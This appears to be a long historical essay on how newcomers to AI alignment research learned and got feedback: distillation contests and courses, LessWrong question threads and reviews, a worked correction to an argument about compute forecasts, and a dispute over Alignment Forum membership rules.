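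Researchers had already sought a specialist twelve days earlier, when they advertised a job helping them communicate infra-Bayesianism, a difficult mathematical theory of how to reason when none of the hypotheses one can consider is exactly right. But a mathematician in the comments was skeptical of relieving researchers of the duty to explain their work. Authors in arithmetic geometry, one of the commenter's two fields, do most of the explaining themselves. Incomplete explanations are normal in the other, enumerative geometry, and the commenter granted only that this sometimes lets people move faster.

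### From source to post

To write a distillation, people usually chose a source, found its core claim, built an example, checked the draft with the original author, and posted it. Adam Khoja, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, distilled Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) into *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), which won a student contest that the call had inspired.

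Wentworth mainly argues that we can learn what agents are like inside by studying what their environment rewards. Evolution eliminates some animals, markets bankrupt some traders, and developers discard some AI designs. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of agent tends to survive such a process. Wentworth wants these results to describe an agent's "type signature", and opens the post by asking what data structures could represent a goal.

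Khoja first explains that, in programming, a type signature specifies what kind of thing a function takes in and what kind it gives back. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same type signature, because both turn a number into a number. An agent's type signature describes the agent's parts in the same general way, along with how they connect to each other and to the world.

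Khoja invented the robots that come next. Robots A and B both mop and polish floors. A prefers a polished floor until it has polished one, then prefers it unpolished, so it applies and removes polish forever. If someone holds a photograph of another room in front of A's camera, A acts as if it were in that room. B polishes the floor and moves on, and it tries to see around any photograph that blocks its view. A builder who keeps the robots that work best will end up with robots structured more like B. Robot C can only give itself instructions in English, so it stands beside the mop and repeats "pick up mop" without picking it up.

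Khoja uses one family of results, the coherence theorems, to show what a selection theorem looks like. Wentworth had covered them in a sentence and three brief notes. Khoja spells out what a simplified version assumes:

1. The environment favors agents that gain the most of some measurable resource, such as money.
2. The agents represent different possible states of the world.
3. Their actions are bets, which may cost some of the resource now and pay out later depending on the state of the world.
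4. Each agent has some way of choosing among bets.

Under these assumptions, the best way of choosing is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and agents that choose differently do worse. Khoja then lists the theorem's weaknesses, drawing partly on a comment and another post by Wentworth. For example, the theorem assumes that a "resource" exists, although nothing in basic physics corresponds to one.

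To make room, Khoja cut most of the other theorems Wentworth mentions and nearly all of the advice on how to prove new ones. The advice was a large part of the original because Wentworth was trying to recruit researchers. Khoja, writing for people with no technical background who wanted to know what the program was, sent anyone interested in joining it back to Wentworth.

The weak point was the technical detail. Khoja wrote that A's goal caused trouble because it took the current state of the room as input. A commenter, who thought this was probably the best-written contest entry so far, pointed out that B's goal probably does too. The difference is in what comes out. B can give each state of the room a number and act to increase it, whereas A turns each state into an action or a preferred next state. If A had a utility function *u*, it would need both

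*u*(polished) > *u*(unpolished) and *u*(unpolished) > *u*(polished)

which is impossible. Another reader defended Khoja's wording on the ground that A's target changes with the room and B's does not. Khoja offered to make corrections once the contest results were out, but the published post still has the original sentence.

An author can catch this sort of mistake before publication. Rohin Shah posted a draft newsletter summary under Wentworth's original post, presenting selection theorems as a way to predict the AIs that people build. Wentworth replied that their most important use was probably understanding human values, and Shah rewrote the summary.

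However, checking takes up the author's time, which the call was meant to save. Wentworth tested this trade-off three weeks later with *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022), a mathematical argument with no examples or motivation, hoping that someone else would write a readable version. A reader added a $500 bounty.

The argument concerns decisions that people or machines make with different information. A simple case has an agent that doesn't know which world *x* it is in and sees only a clue *o*. It follows a rule that assigns an action *a* to each clue, and the action produces a result *u*(*a*, *x*). Suppose that no other rule, including rules that randomize, would do better in one world without doing worse in another. Then the rule maximizes some weighted total of the results across all worlds, and the weights can serve as probabilities.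 Since the agent can choose a separate action for each clue, the total is largest when every choice maximizes

Σ *P*(*x* | *o*) *u*(*a*, *x*)

summed over *x*. This is the expected result given the clue. An agent that wastes nothing therefore acts as if it were updating its beliefs on what it sees.

Thomas Kwa posted an explanation on 5 May. Kwa understood the mathematics in only two or three hours, but the whole job took about three days, plus roughly two hours of Wentworth's time for drafts and conversations. Wentworth had estimated in the comments on the original request that writing it up himself would take about a full day, so the arrangement saved him most of a day but took Kwa about three. That could still be worthwhile if Kwa learned a lot or many people read the result, but Kwa was not satisfied with it and thought the original point had been fairly obvious. Kwa suggested that distillers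 would do more good by working with authors who wrote less clearly than Wentworth, or by asking researchers about ideas they were too busy to write down.

Posting a distillation carried a risk for anyone who hoped for an academic career. One reader of the call had rewritten a textbook chapter on aging in livelier language, with full credit to its author, but when the reader asked academics on Reddit about publishing it, several called it plagiarism. Another reader thought that a sentence at the top naming and linking the source would satisfy almost any academic, and Khoja's post begins with such a sentence.

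### A contest and a course

EA UC Berkeley, an effective altruism student group, ran the contest. Its *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) invited university students in any country to enter by 20 May. Entrants chose a piece of alignment research, said which part needed explaining, and wrote a clearer version with a new example or application. They could also propose a new solution to the problem the research addressed. The suggested sources included Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization* and several posts by Wentworth. Prizes totalled up to $8,750, with $2,500 for the winner.

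At first the entry form accepted only PDFs. After readers pointed out that more people would see a LessWrong post and could comment on it, the organizer opened the form to links. One commenter worried that a student could easily write something that sounded good but contained subtle misunderstandings. The organizer expected at least one judge to work on alignment full-time.

In the end there were five judges, all of whom worked in the field, and two read each entry. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, gave an overall rating out of 10, and could add points for any other exceptional quality. The announced criteria had also included "rigor of work", but the organizer's later description of the rubric left it out. To allow for strict and generous judges, the organizer divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from someone who averaged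 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries were above average with both judges. The organizer ranked their adjusted scores in one list and added each entry's two ranks, and the lowest totals won.

The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities, after the organizer removed duplicates and earlier drafts, and 17 won money. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make an AI misclassify it. Earlier, 165 people had filled in a form to express interest, and they may or may not have included most of the entrants. The organizer and helpers spent about 130 to 150 hours on the contest.

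The organizer judged the contest worthwhile mainly because of the people it found. Most of the five Berkeley entrants had never been in contact with the student group, and event organizers asked for the winners' names. After consulting Wentworth, the organizer reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS. The original plan had listed useful explanations only as a possible benefit, after recruiting students and keeping them interested. By that standard the contest did reasonably well, but it did more to find talented people than to answer Wentworth's call.

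A six-week course came closer to what Wentworth had asked for. Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall, a Cambridge student who had won one of the $500 prizes, planned it for people who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals or had equivalent knowledge. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a trial starting in the week of 16 September, with three to five groups, each made up of three or four people and a facilitator. Participants would spend the first week on what makes a distillation valuable and the second on what makes good papers and writers effective. They would then learn how to break down a difficult source, spend two weeks writing a distillation with feedback, and finish by reviewing whether their ideas about good writing had worked.

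Wentworth had seen an earlier plan and told Hallgren and McDougall to rebuild it from scratch, and they were grateful for the advice. One applicant still found the opening too theoretical and wanted to write something short in the first week, get comments and revise it. This seems right, because Hallgren and McDougall admitted they weren't sure what made a distillation great, and two weeks of discussion were unlikely to settle the question.

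### What counts as a distillation

Many people disliked the word "distillation". Distilling a liquid concentrates it, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof adds examples, diagrams and repetition. One researcher, who was happy to pay for such work, said that "dilution & blending" would describe it better. Others preferred "pedagogy", "explainer" or "review", or asked why alignment researchers needed a special term for teaching and writing. Khoja's post does some of each, dropping most of Wentworth's theorems and adding three robots. The word also had an older use on the site. In *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, it means condensing a long conversation so that later readers can see where it ended up.

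A more important disagreement was about where explanation stops and research begins. In a comment on the Practicum's curriculum, a reader complained that the suggested projects included mapping routes to AGI and connecting separate areas of research. The reader took a distillation to mean a clearer or shorter account of one existing work or one person's ideas, and thought the term was "hopelessly stretched" if it covered any readable piece that drew on several sources. Hallgren replied that a distillation "takes existing research and reinterprets it in a new light".

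The broad definition has some merit, because a person who tries to explain an argument may discover that it is wrong, which is a research result. In *The benefits of distillation in research* (2023), Hallgren argued that researchers often make progress by recognizing that a problem resembles one already solved elsewhere, and that clear summaries let them look in more places. But the narrow definition was more useful to a beginner, because it described a task that someone could finish in a few days and that the original author could check. The broad one also included work such as mapping the routes to AGI, which is hard for anyone.

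### Too many beginners

One LessWrong user later commented under Wentworth's call that a "Distillation Wave" had followed it, though the user wasn't sure the call had caused it. The user thought some of the results were great but many were mediocre, and now flinched on seeing "distillation" in a title. The user considered it reasonable to write a distillation in order to learn, and had sometimes recommended it, but thought that most people who did so were not yet skilled and that together they had made good distillations harder to find.

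The user did not blame the call, which had listed the necessary skills and recommended investing in them. The contests and training programs that followed mostly asked for distillations, and asking for distillations doesn't automatically produce dedicated distillers.

Readers' votes offer some support for this account. *Distillation & Pedagogy* lists eight alignment posts from 2022 with "distillation" or "distilled" in their titles, and six of them have fewer than 25 karma. The highest, with 150, is Lawrence Chan's explanation and critique of shard theory, a theory of how training shapes an AI's values. Chan was already an experienced researcher. Mark Xu's 2020 explanation of an argument about the Solomonoff prior has 181. Karma is a crude measure of clarity, since it also reflects how many people care about the topic, and Khoja's winning post has only 41. Nobody seems to have tested whether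 readers understood the research better after reading any of these posts.

Issa Rice had predicted the problem in May 2022, seven weeks after the call. Rice thought that almost nobody knew how to produce good explanations reliably, so encouragement and prize money would yield mostly mediocre ones. Rice compared the skill to writing mathematical proofs, which bright high school students do terribly until they take a course or read a few textbooks. No such course existed for explanations. Mentors could help, but their knowledge would reach only a small circle. Rice wanted people to study explanation as a science, but described the list of ideas in *Exposition as science* (2022) as disorganized.

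Wentworth broadly agreed with this criticism, replying that the call had been worth writing because it took little effort, but that it had not addressed the main bottleneck. Wentworth was more hopeful about finding good explainers, because their work is public and even a non-expert can judge much of it. Readers may feel they have understood an idea when they haven't, so Wentworth suggested having them use it for something. The contest's judges already knew the field, so they were not well placed to apply that test.

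### From posts to a reference site

Some of the effort moved from individual posts to a shared reference work. Stampy's AI Safety Info, which Robert Miles started, is an interactive collection of answers to questions about existential risk from AI, at AISafety.info. In autumn 2023 it had 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts. By then the team had run two "Distillation Fellowships", in each of which a few paid editors spent three months improving the material. The fellowships gave several people the sustained practice that Wentworth had recommended, and the site gave their work a permanent place where others could correct it.

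The project also held writing weekends for volunteers. At the one in June 2023, articles usually had a main author, but the organizers asked participants to edit one another's work and considered that help when awarding prizes. The best entry won $1,000.

People had wondered since the spring of 2022 whether language models could distill research. One reader of Wentworth's call asked when they would be able to distill LessWrong's older posts, and another thought the attempt would mostly be entertaining. A team planning such tools for alignment researchers published *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* and hoped the tools would relieve part of the problem. By the June 2023 weekend, Stampy allowed participants to have a language model write the first draft, provided they marked it and took responsibility for anything the model made up. They also had to know the subject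 well enough to spot fabrications, which ruled out anyone writing an article to learn its subject.

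## Posting on LessWrong and learning from the comments

People explaining someone else's research could ask that researcher to check the explanation, but people with ideas of their own often had nobody to ask. A PhD student can take a half-finished argument to a supervisor, who will usually know whether it is old, wrong or worth another month of work. Most newcomers to alignment had no supervisor, so they posted their arguments on LessWrong and waited for replies. Others began by commenting, including Steven Byrnes, who later became a full-time alignment researcher.

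Comments could do only part of a supervisor's job, because commenters read whatever interested them and had no obligation to help choose a problem or follow the work through successive drafts. But an author could hear from several specialists in an afternoon, including some who would never have taken them on as a student.

### What happened to a first post

A moderator looked at a new user's first post before it appeared in the site's listings. Posts started on the author's personal blog, a section that most visitors didn't see unless they changed a setting. Moderators moved a post to the front page if they thought it would interest the site's readers generally, would not become dated quickly, and tried to explain rather than persuade. Readers voted posts up or down. Votes from people with more karma counted for more, and posts with high scores stayed visible longer.

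Even so, most posts were visible only briefly. A critic of the site, commenting on Habryka's *Review AI Alignment posts…* (2023), complained that people read a post only in its first couple of days, or perhaps its first few weeks, unless the moderators featured it or it was hugely popular. Academic papers, by contrast, gain readers as citations accumulate. A beginner whose post got no reply in its first week would probably never get one.

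Nobody seems to have counted how many comments a typical first post received, or how many received none. The Forum's totals for 2021 give an average of about four and a half comments per post, but that includes long arguments under well-known researchers' posts. Even their posts could get no comments. The first six posts in Demski's *Pointing at Normativity* have 18, 9, 15, 15, 6 and 0 comments on the Forum.

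Anecdotal evidence also suggests that some posts received less feedback than their writers wanted. In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began an unofficial trial of in-depth reviews, and *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (adamShimi, 2021) asked Forum users which posts to examine. Of the five people who responded, three named posts of their own that had received less feedback than they wanted. Charlie Steiner had received none at all on one post. Gordon Seidoh Worley couldn't tell whether readers had ignored a method because they disagreed with it, found it too obvious, or had some other reason. A fourth person had written a post explaining why quantum computing would not help with alignment, and some readers had gotten in touch to ask why the writer thought it would. These were all established users, so beginners presumably did worse.

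### Smaller ways to take part

Newcomers who weren't ready to write a full post could keep a page of short notes, called shortform, which was available to every user. They could also introduce themselves and ask minor questions in the regular open threads.

Some people found it hard even to ask a question. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. One reader had several questions about it but was afraid of being yelled at, did not want to look uninformed, and felt that people were expected to do a lot of research before asking. This reader instead started the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* (2022). People could post questions without first searching for an answer, and could ask on behalf of someone else, or pretend to, which made it easier to hide their own ignorance. Under the rules, people answering should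 not scold anyone for being unprepared, should explain rather than just post a link, and should think very carefully before downvoting a question.

In one exchange, a participant asked why people expected every AGI to be a utility maximizer. The question got more than a dozen conflicting replies. One person wrote that an AGI that was not a utility maximizer would usually make more progress toward its goals by turning itself into one. Another wrote that all existing machine learning systems were already utility maximizers, because they are trained to minimize an error function. Somebody then pointed out that this describes the training and may not describe the trained model. A commenter described humans as maximizers whose reward function keeps changing, and a skeptic replied that a function that can change from moment to moment will explain any behavior. Shah had made a similar point in *Value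 Learning* with the twitching robot.

These are good objections, and a supervisor would have told the student so. In the thread, the questioner had to judge the replies without knowing much about the subject or the people who wrote them. The format worked better for practical questions. A machine learning engineer who had children and didn't want to restart their career asked how to help, and an employee of 80,000 Hours replied with two sources of personal advice.

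Robert Miles's volunteers later ran similar threads every month and used the questions and answers for Stampy. Asking in these safer threads didn't guarantee an answer. In *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, one participant said they would repeat every question that had not yet received a satisfactory reply.

Senior researchers sometimes took questions too. In Christiano's *AMA* ("ask me anything", 2021), anyone could leave a question as a comment, and Christiano promised to spend at least a day answering. The session drew 144 comments. One person asked who the best critic of Christiano's research was and what that critic had been right about, which a beginner could hardly learn from papers. Another asked why Christiano had left OpenAI, and he explained that it was largely because he wanted to do more theoretical work.

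### An argument over a trillion times more computing power

In a 2021 thread, commenters corrected a mistake and then corrected an error in that correction. The thread began with *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, the first review from Shimi, Collman and Perret's trial.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post, had asked what AI developers could do if they suddenly had a trillion times more computing power, or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Kokotajlo was building on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much extra computing power developers would need to build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, using only the ideas of 2020. Cotra put the chance that 12 OOMs would be enough at 50%. Kokotajlo thought it was about 80%, and that people who agreed should expect transformative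 AI sooner than Cotra did.

Shimi, Collman and Perret wrote that this argument mattered mostly if developers could get 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, or a trillion times more, within a short time. Kokotajlo replied that the post did not assume this, and that nobody would have anything like that much soon. The argument was about smaller increases. If 12 OOMs would probably be enough, then 6 OOMs, or a million times more, is more likely to be enough than it would otherwise seem.

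One of the reviewers reread the post and found that they had misread "by" as "at" where Kokotajlo wrote that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain amount of computing power. But the reviewer still saw a gap in the argument, because they didn't see why showing how to make something for 10^12 dollars should change anyone's mind about making it for 10^6.

Kokotajlo answered with an example about a bridge. Suppose you have no idea how much steel a new bridge will need, and your guesses range from a hundred tons to a billion. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You discard the guesses that are now too high and divide their probability among the rest in proportion to how likely each already was, so even the lowest guess becomes more likely. The reviewer agreed that updating works this way.

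Another commenter then showed that the proportional rule can fail. In the example, you toss two fair coins and score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. You look only at the second coin and see heads, which rules out a score of 3.

| Score | Chance before looking | Proportional rule | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
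| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The second coin carries no information about the first, so the chance of a 1 can't have changed. Kokotajlo spotted the reason. Seeing heads rules out a score of 3, but it also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, namely heads followed by tails. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(1 | second coin heads) = (½ × ½) / ½ = ½

The proportional rule is right only when the evidence bears equally on all the possibilities that remain.

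Kokotajlo then worked out the equivalent for AI. Suppose that fewer than 7 OOMs will be enough if researchers soon have new ideas, that 7 to 12 will be enough if they don't but current methods keep improving with scale, and that otherwise it will take more than 12. For illustration, let the chance of new ideas be 20% and the chance that current methods scale be 37.5%, independently of each other. The chance that 12 OOMs are enough is then 50%, as in Cotra's forecast. If Kokotajlo's post convinces you that current methods scale, the chance of needing 7 to 12 OOMs rises from 30% to 80%, but the chance of needing fewer than 7 stays at 20%, whereas the proportional rule would have doubled it to 40%.

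Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought current methods might scale well enough to succeed long before 7 orders of magnitude. The commenter agreed that the chance of success with small increases should rise somewhat, but less than proportionally. They still disagreed, but they had found the assumption they disagreed about, which was in neither the original post nor the review. Kokotajlo later wrote a longer version of the argument and acknowledged that the post should have said more about this step.

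Readers of the review could easily miss all this. When Raymond Arnold recommended the review about two years later in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Kokotajlo objected that the reviewer had seriously misunderstood the post. Arnold agreed that the description was unfair and said ideally he would have read more of the exchange beneath it.

### Watching experts disagree

Between November 2021 and February 2022, MIRI published a much larger set of arguments. Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* describes them as chatroom logs in chronological order. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Shah, Cotra and Carl Shulman of FHI among the participants. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* calls the logs "relatively raw and unedited".

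In one of them, Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about how much anyone can predict about advanced AI from abstract ideas. Two of the ideas were recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at making itself better, and consequentialism, in which it chooses actions for their results. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of study notes on the logs, Yudkowsky defended both as useful descriptions of the real world. Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. The two also moved between discussing AI itself and discussing how to reason about such questions.

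The logs were useful to someone who had read only finished essays. *AGI Safety from First Principles* had presented Ngo's case for AI risk as a series of steps, any of which might be wrong. The logs showed which steps Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over, what each accepted as evidence, and how they responded when an argument failed to persuade. The public could question the participants afterward, and the closing discussion, held mainly on 2 March 2022, has 199 comments. It attracted at least one outsider, a blogger who doubted that human-level AI would ever exist and did not normally follow such debates (*What is AI alignment about?*, 2022).

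A beginner could not learn from the logs who was right. A participant in Habryka's thread thought that such efforts had changed many readers' views but not those of the people arguing. Another wanted experts from opposing schools to spend six months solely on their disagreements, since a week of talk was unlikely to settle anything. Shah replied that he had already spent about six months on such debates, though not with any one person, and that the hard part was finding an approach that would make progress.

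The conversation logs also taught beginners little about what to work on. Habryka agreed with many of Yudkowsky's arguments but found them "kind of closed off", because anyone who accepted them had much less idea how to make progress on alignment. Habryka wanted further conversations in which people took the arguments as given and discussed what to do next. *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* won a silver prize in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, although the organizer considered it fairly hard to read and short of easily digestible takeaways. It came tenth out of 149 in the vote that year, and three other logs placed 49th, 100th and 107th.

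### Attempts at formal review

That vote was part of LessWrong's annual Review. Each winter from 2019, users voted to nominate posts that were at least a year old, wrote reviews of them, and voted again to rank them. *The 2021 Review Phase* asked reviewers to consider whether a post was good, how the author could improve it, and how it fitted with other work. A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote.

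*Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted, but only 149 of the 452 nominated posts, about a third, received a review. Reviews had been scarce before. Halfway through the second Review, the organizers had 51, compared with 118 in the whole of the first, and *Review Voting Thread* asked users to vote on which posts most needed a review. People were much more willing to comment. LessWrong lists 78 comments and one review for Wentworth's *The Plan*, and 90 comments and three reviews for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a report from the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows.

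Arnold thought that careful reviewing was a lot of work for little reward, so he paid reviewers. A review that gave some reasons for liking or disliking a post earned $50, one that made a good effort to evaluate the post earned $100, and a very comprehensive one could earn up to $1,000. When he had awarded $4,425, he reported that nobody had yet written a particularly in-depth review.

Habryka wanted to find out whether the same system could serve alignment research. Many people in the field had said they wanted more review, but Habryka was reluctant to create an official process while researchers still disagreed about what counted as good work. So in the thread, Habryka encouraged researchers to review some of the 88 alignment posts nominated that year and to suggest better methods.

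Shah, whom Habryka had named as one of those people, was not optimistic. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated claims without arguing for them, but reviewers could fix that only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing. A review is useful for its details, and Shah wrote that commenters on the two sites "don't seem very good at engaging with details". The typical commenter also didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper.

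One reply was that a reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the author, not be better than them. Shah conceded this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems. Others pointed out that academic review didn't reliably solve the problem. A researcher who was considering starting an alignment journal wrote that existing venues had few reviewers who knew the subject, that many of their reviews showed little effort, and that a four-month wait counted as fast. Shah also acknowledged that bad academic reviews often dismiss a paper as unimportant or unoriginal without justifying it. But academics recognize such a review as bad, and LessWrong had no similar expectation.

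Some evidence from the site supports Shah. In the top entry in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, the reviewer begins by admitting that they wrote a mildly critical comment on the post without really engaging with its idea. They were surprised that readers had voted the comment to the top.

The best reviews were much better than Shah predicted. One of Kokotajlo's five scenarios involved training an enormous language model and then using an evolutionary search to find good ways of prompting it. The reviewer nostalgebraist calculated what the same search would look like on the budget of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Each run would allow 10,000 evaluations instead of 100 million, and the search could have about 1,600 steps instead of 50,000. Nostalgebraist asked why nobody had tried this smaller search and what the larger numbers would achieve, objecting that Kokotajlo had listed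 the project's inputs without saying what it would produce. Kokotajlo accepted that the scenarios needed a lot more support.

A reviewer called Akash gave a newcomer's view of ELK. The report had been one of his first encounters with AI safety, and he had entered a contest to solve the problem it posed. The report's method was to propose a way of training an honest AI, look for a case in which it would fail, and try again. Akash thought that seeing this method at work was the most valuable part of the report, and that trying it himself had taught him why alignment was hard. But he had heard many people ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem or only a piece of it, and he wanted the report to make this clearer.

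Beginners could not count on this kind of attention. The annual Review came at least a year after publication, when the author might have moved on, and it favored posts that were already popular. Experts also gave much of their feedback in private. Shah regularly sent authors comments on their papers, and estimated that making the comments public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because strangers would need more explanation. He doubted that the technical reviews he did post were of much use to anyone but the author, though that would have been enough for a beginner with no supervisor.

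Shimi, Collman and Perret's trial came closer to providing that. Jérémy Perret, who was himself looking for experience and a job in AI safety, reviewed Demski's *Learning Normativity* in June 2021. It proposes that AI should learn norms for correct behavior even though no human feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example was language learning, but Perret objected that language has no single standard of correctness, since journalists and novelists follow different rules. He also thought that a technical section at the end belonged in a separate post, and that Demski had shown the goals were useful but had not argued that safety depended on them.

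Readers ranked the trial's first review 144th of 149 in the vote on 2021's posts, while the post it criticized came eighth. In the next Review, at least six of the ten winners listed in *First round of review prizes for this year* had reviewed their own work.

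## Getting a post onto the Alignment Forum: who could post and how

An author whose LessWrong post had held up in the comments might then want it on the Alignment Forum, where readers expected only work that someone in the field had selected. This was hard to plan for because outsiders could not submit directly to the Forum until August 2021, and an author who heard nothing couldn't tell whether the post had been rejected or overlooked.

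### The rules before August 2021

Members published directly on the Forum. Everyone else posted on LessWrong and hoped that a member or an administrator would notice the work and promote it. Each post had to be promoted separately.

Comments moved from LessWrong to the Forum more easily than posts did. Any Forum member could promote a comment, and the software promoted one automatically when a member replied to it from the Forum. At one stage only eight people, including Garrabrant, Demski, Shah and Habryka, could move a non-member's post. Other members could suggest a post, and a moderator known as Vaniver usually handled the suggestions.

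One LessWrong user found the selection of posts arbitrary. The Forum had taken the user's comparison of decision theories but not a post about deliberation or two questions for other researchers, which the user considered more relevant. The user asked for an explanation of the system or more control over it. Failing that, the user wanted all of their posts taken off the Forum, because researchers who saw only their Forum profile would get the wrong idea of the user's work. The moderators had probably been busy or hadn't noticed the missing posts, rather than rejecting them. One moderator admitted to promoting posts haphazardly and perhaps never having promoted one they didn't already know about.

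### What members could do and how they got in

The Forum's 50 to 100 members could publish without review and promote other people's work to all Forum readers. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the LessWrong team gave this power to promote as one reason why working on alignment professionally was not enough for membership, "even if you are doing really great work". A researcher at DeepMind or OpenAI might therefore not be a member. The team was likely to offer membership only after several members were excited about someone's work, and it warned that the group would not grow quickly.

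The Forum had an application form, which said that it accepted very few new members and advised visitors to post on LessWrong, but also invited them to link to any technical work they had done. *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* complained that the form gave little idea of what work would be enough. It didn't ask for fixed criteria and was happy for the moderators to use their judgment, but suggested that more detail would encourage people to work toward the right level.

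In practice, an administrator occasionally went through the applications. Shortly before MIRI's summer fellows were due to publish blog posts one day, an administrator reviewed a batch of old applications and approved three or four people. The same administrator said people usually became members by writing good LessWrong comments that got promoted, doing alignment work good enough for the administrator to recognize their name, or attending an event whose participants the team wanted as members. Someone without connections could rely only on writing for LessWrong. The FAQ also recommended this, saying that an offer was "quite possible" for someone whose contributions there were consistently promoted.

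### Peter Hase's three applications

In August 2020 Peter Hase, a PhD student researching interpretability, began a long review of the subject. Owen Shen, who was already a Forum member, joined him. They finished *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* in April 2021 and published it on the Forum. Hase described his own attempts to join the Forum in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

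Hase applied twice in 2020, giving more details of his research the second time, and never heard back. In December Shen contacted a moderator, who suggested publishing the review on LessWrong and letting the moderators promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the Forum directly. Hase then applied a third time, explained the collaboration, and again got no reply. He learned only the week before publication, when Shen asked again, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators chose to admit them. About six months had passed since his first application.

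Shen posted the review, with Hase listed as co-author. Hase couldn't reply to comments on it, so Shen answered them and made the corrections. A moderator had offered to promote any comments Hase left on the LessWrong copy. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had improved Hase's chances. The moderator said no, and thought Hase's posts would do just as well on LessWrong. It turned out that nobody on the team was responsible for admitting members. The moderator offered to raise this with the others, but soon wrote back that they were too busy for the next few weeks and that Shen should try someone else. Hase decided to complain publicly.

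He had four concerns:

- The Forum was excluding people who would have improved its discussions.
- Other AI researchers would take the field less seriously if they found out. Many already regarded long-term safety as a fringe subject, and Hase wrote that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning it in job talks because it could cost them an offer.
- Alignment researchers and the rationality community were different groups of people, so it was strange to make one site the entrance to the other. Hase hadn't wanted his review to appear only on LessWrong, which he expected most newcomers to see as a place for discussing rationality.
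- A close association with LessWrong might draw alignment research into political disputes, as had happened to climate science.

Hase was least confident about the political risk and said he might be worrying too much. The first two concerns didn't depend on anyone's opinion of LessWrong, and they were harder to dismiss because Hase was the kind of person the Forum would presumably have wanted. He was already publishing on a relevant subject, and a Forum member had chosen to work with him.

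### The administrators' side

*All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies* reproduces part of the exchange, in which Habryka apologized but disagreed with much of the complaint. Some of Hase's trouble had been accidental. The team usually answered questions within a day through a chat button on the site, but Hase didn't know what the button was, and Shen had turned it off years earlier and forgotten about it. Shen had written on Facebook Messenger to Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, who was busy with other projects and treated the messages as a chat between friends. Hase couldn't answer comments because of a bug that let a post's main author reply but not a co-author. Habryka promised to fix it that night.

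The team deliberately never replied to applications. It kept them to consult when it next decided to invite people, and Habryka conceded that "information submission" might have been a better name. Hase said he had expected an answer when he pressed "submit" on something called an application.

Habryka also thought Hase had misunderstood what he was applying for. A member was more like a curator than an author, and most people with posts on the Forum weren't members. The closest academic equivalent was a journal editor or someone on a conference committee, and outsiders also find it hard to see how those people are chosen. Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to explain it on the website.

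The comparison fit the rules better than the practice. One member said they had occasionally promoted comments, had never promoted anyone else's post, and didn't think of curation as something members did. Someone replied that a few members did nearly all the curation. Most members therefore used their status mainly to write and comment freely, which was all Hase had wanted.

Habryka's strongest argument was that, for the people already there, the filter was almost the whole value of the site. When the team was planning the Forum, almost every researcher it consulted said they would not take part in an open online forum, because the quality of nearly all such forums was so low. Habryka also thought that without the connection to LessWrong, which many of these researchers already read, the Forum would have failed as earlier attempts had, with too few regular users to survive.

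This was a good reason to filter what appeared on the Forum, but not a reason for an applicant to wait six months to learn the rules. Hase agreed that the bar could be high, but he wanted to know where it was and suggested publishing acceptance rates or examples of track records that had been good enough.

Hase also proposed trial memberships. Habryka replied that the team had considered them and concluded that having no trial was probably better, since people hate losing something they have been given. Habryka had felt that loss after internships that didn't lead to a job offer, even when the employer had warned that an offer was unlikely. Hase saw the point, but said that a community's unwillingness to try people out made him suspect it wasn't interested in growing.

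Hase and Habryka disagreed most about feedback. Hase called the existing system "a waiting-and-hoping game". He wanted authors to be able to ask for promotion and to get a reason if the answer was no. Habryka estimated that giving feedback on every piece of content would take two or three full-time staff, and expected that rejecting work without reasons would make people angrier than not having a submission system. Hase doubted this. He argued that if the team promised only a one-sentence explanation, people would get what they expected, and anyone annoyed by so short an explanation would surely be more annoyed by none. Habryka advised authors to wait a day and then ask through the chat button. Only one or two people a month did so, and he could have handled ten times as many.

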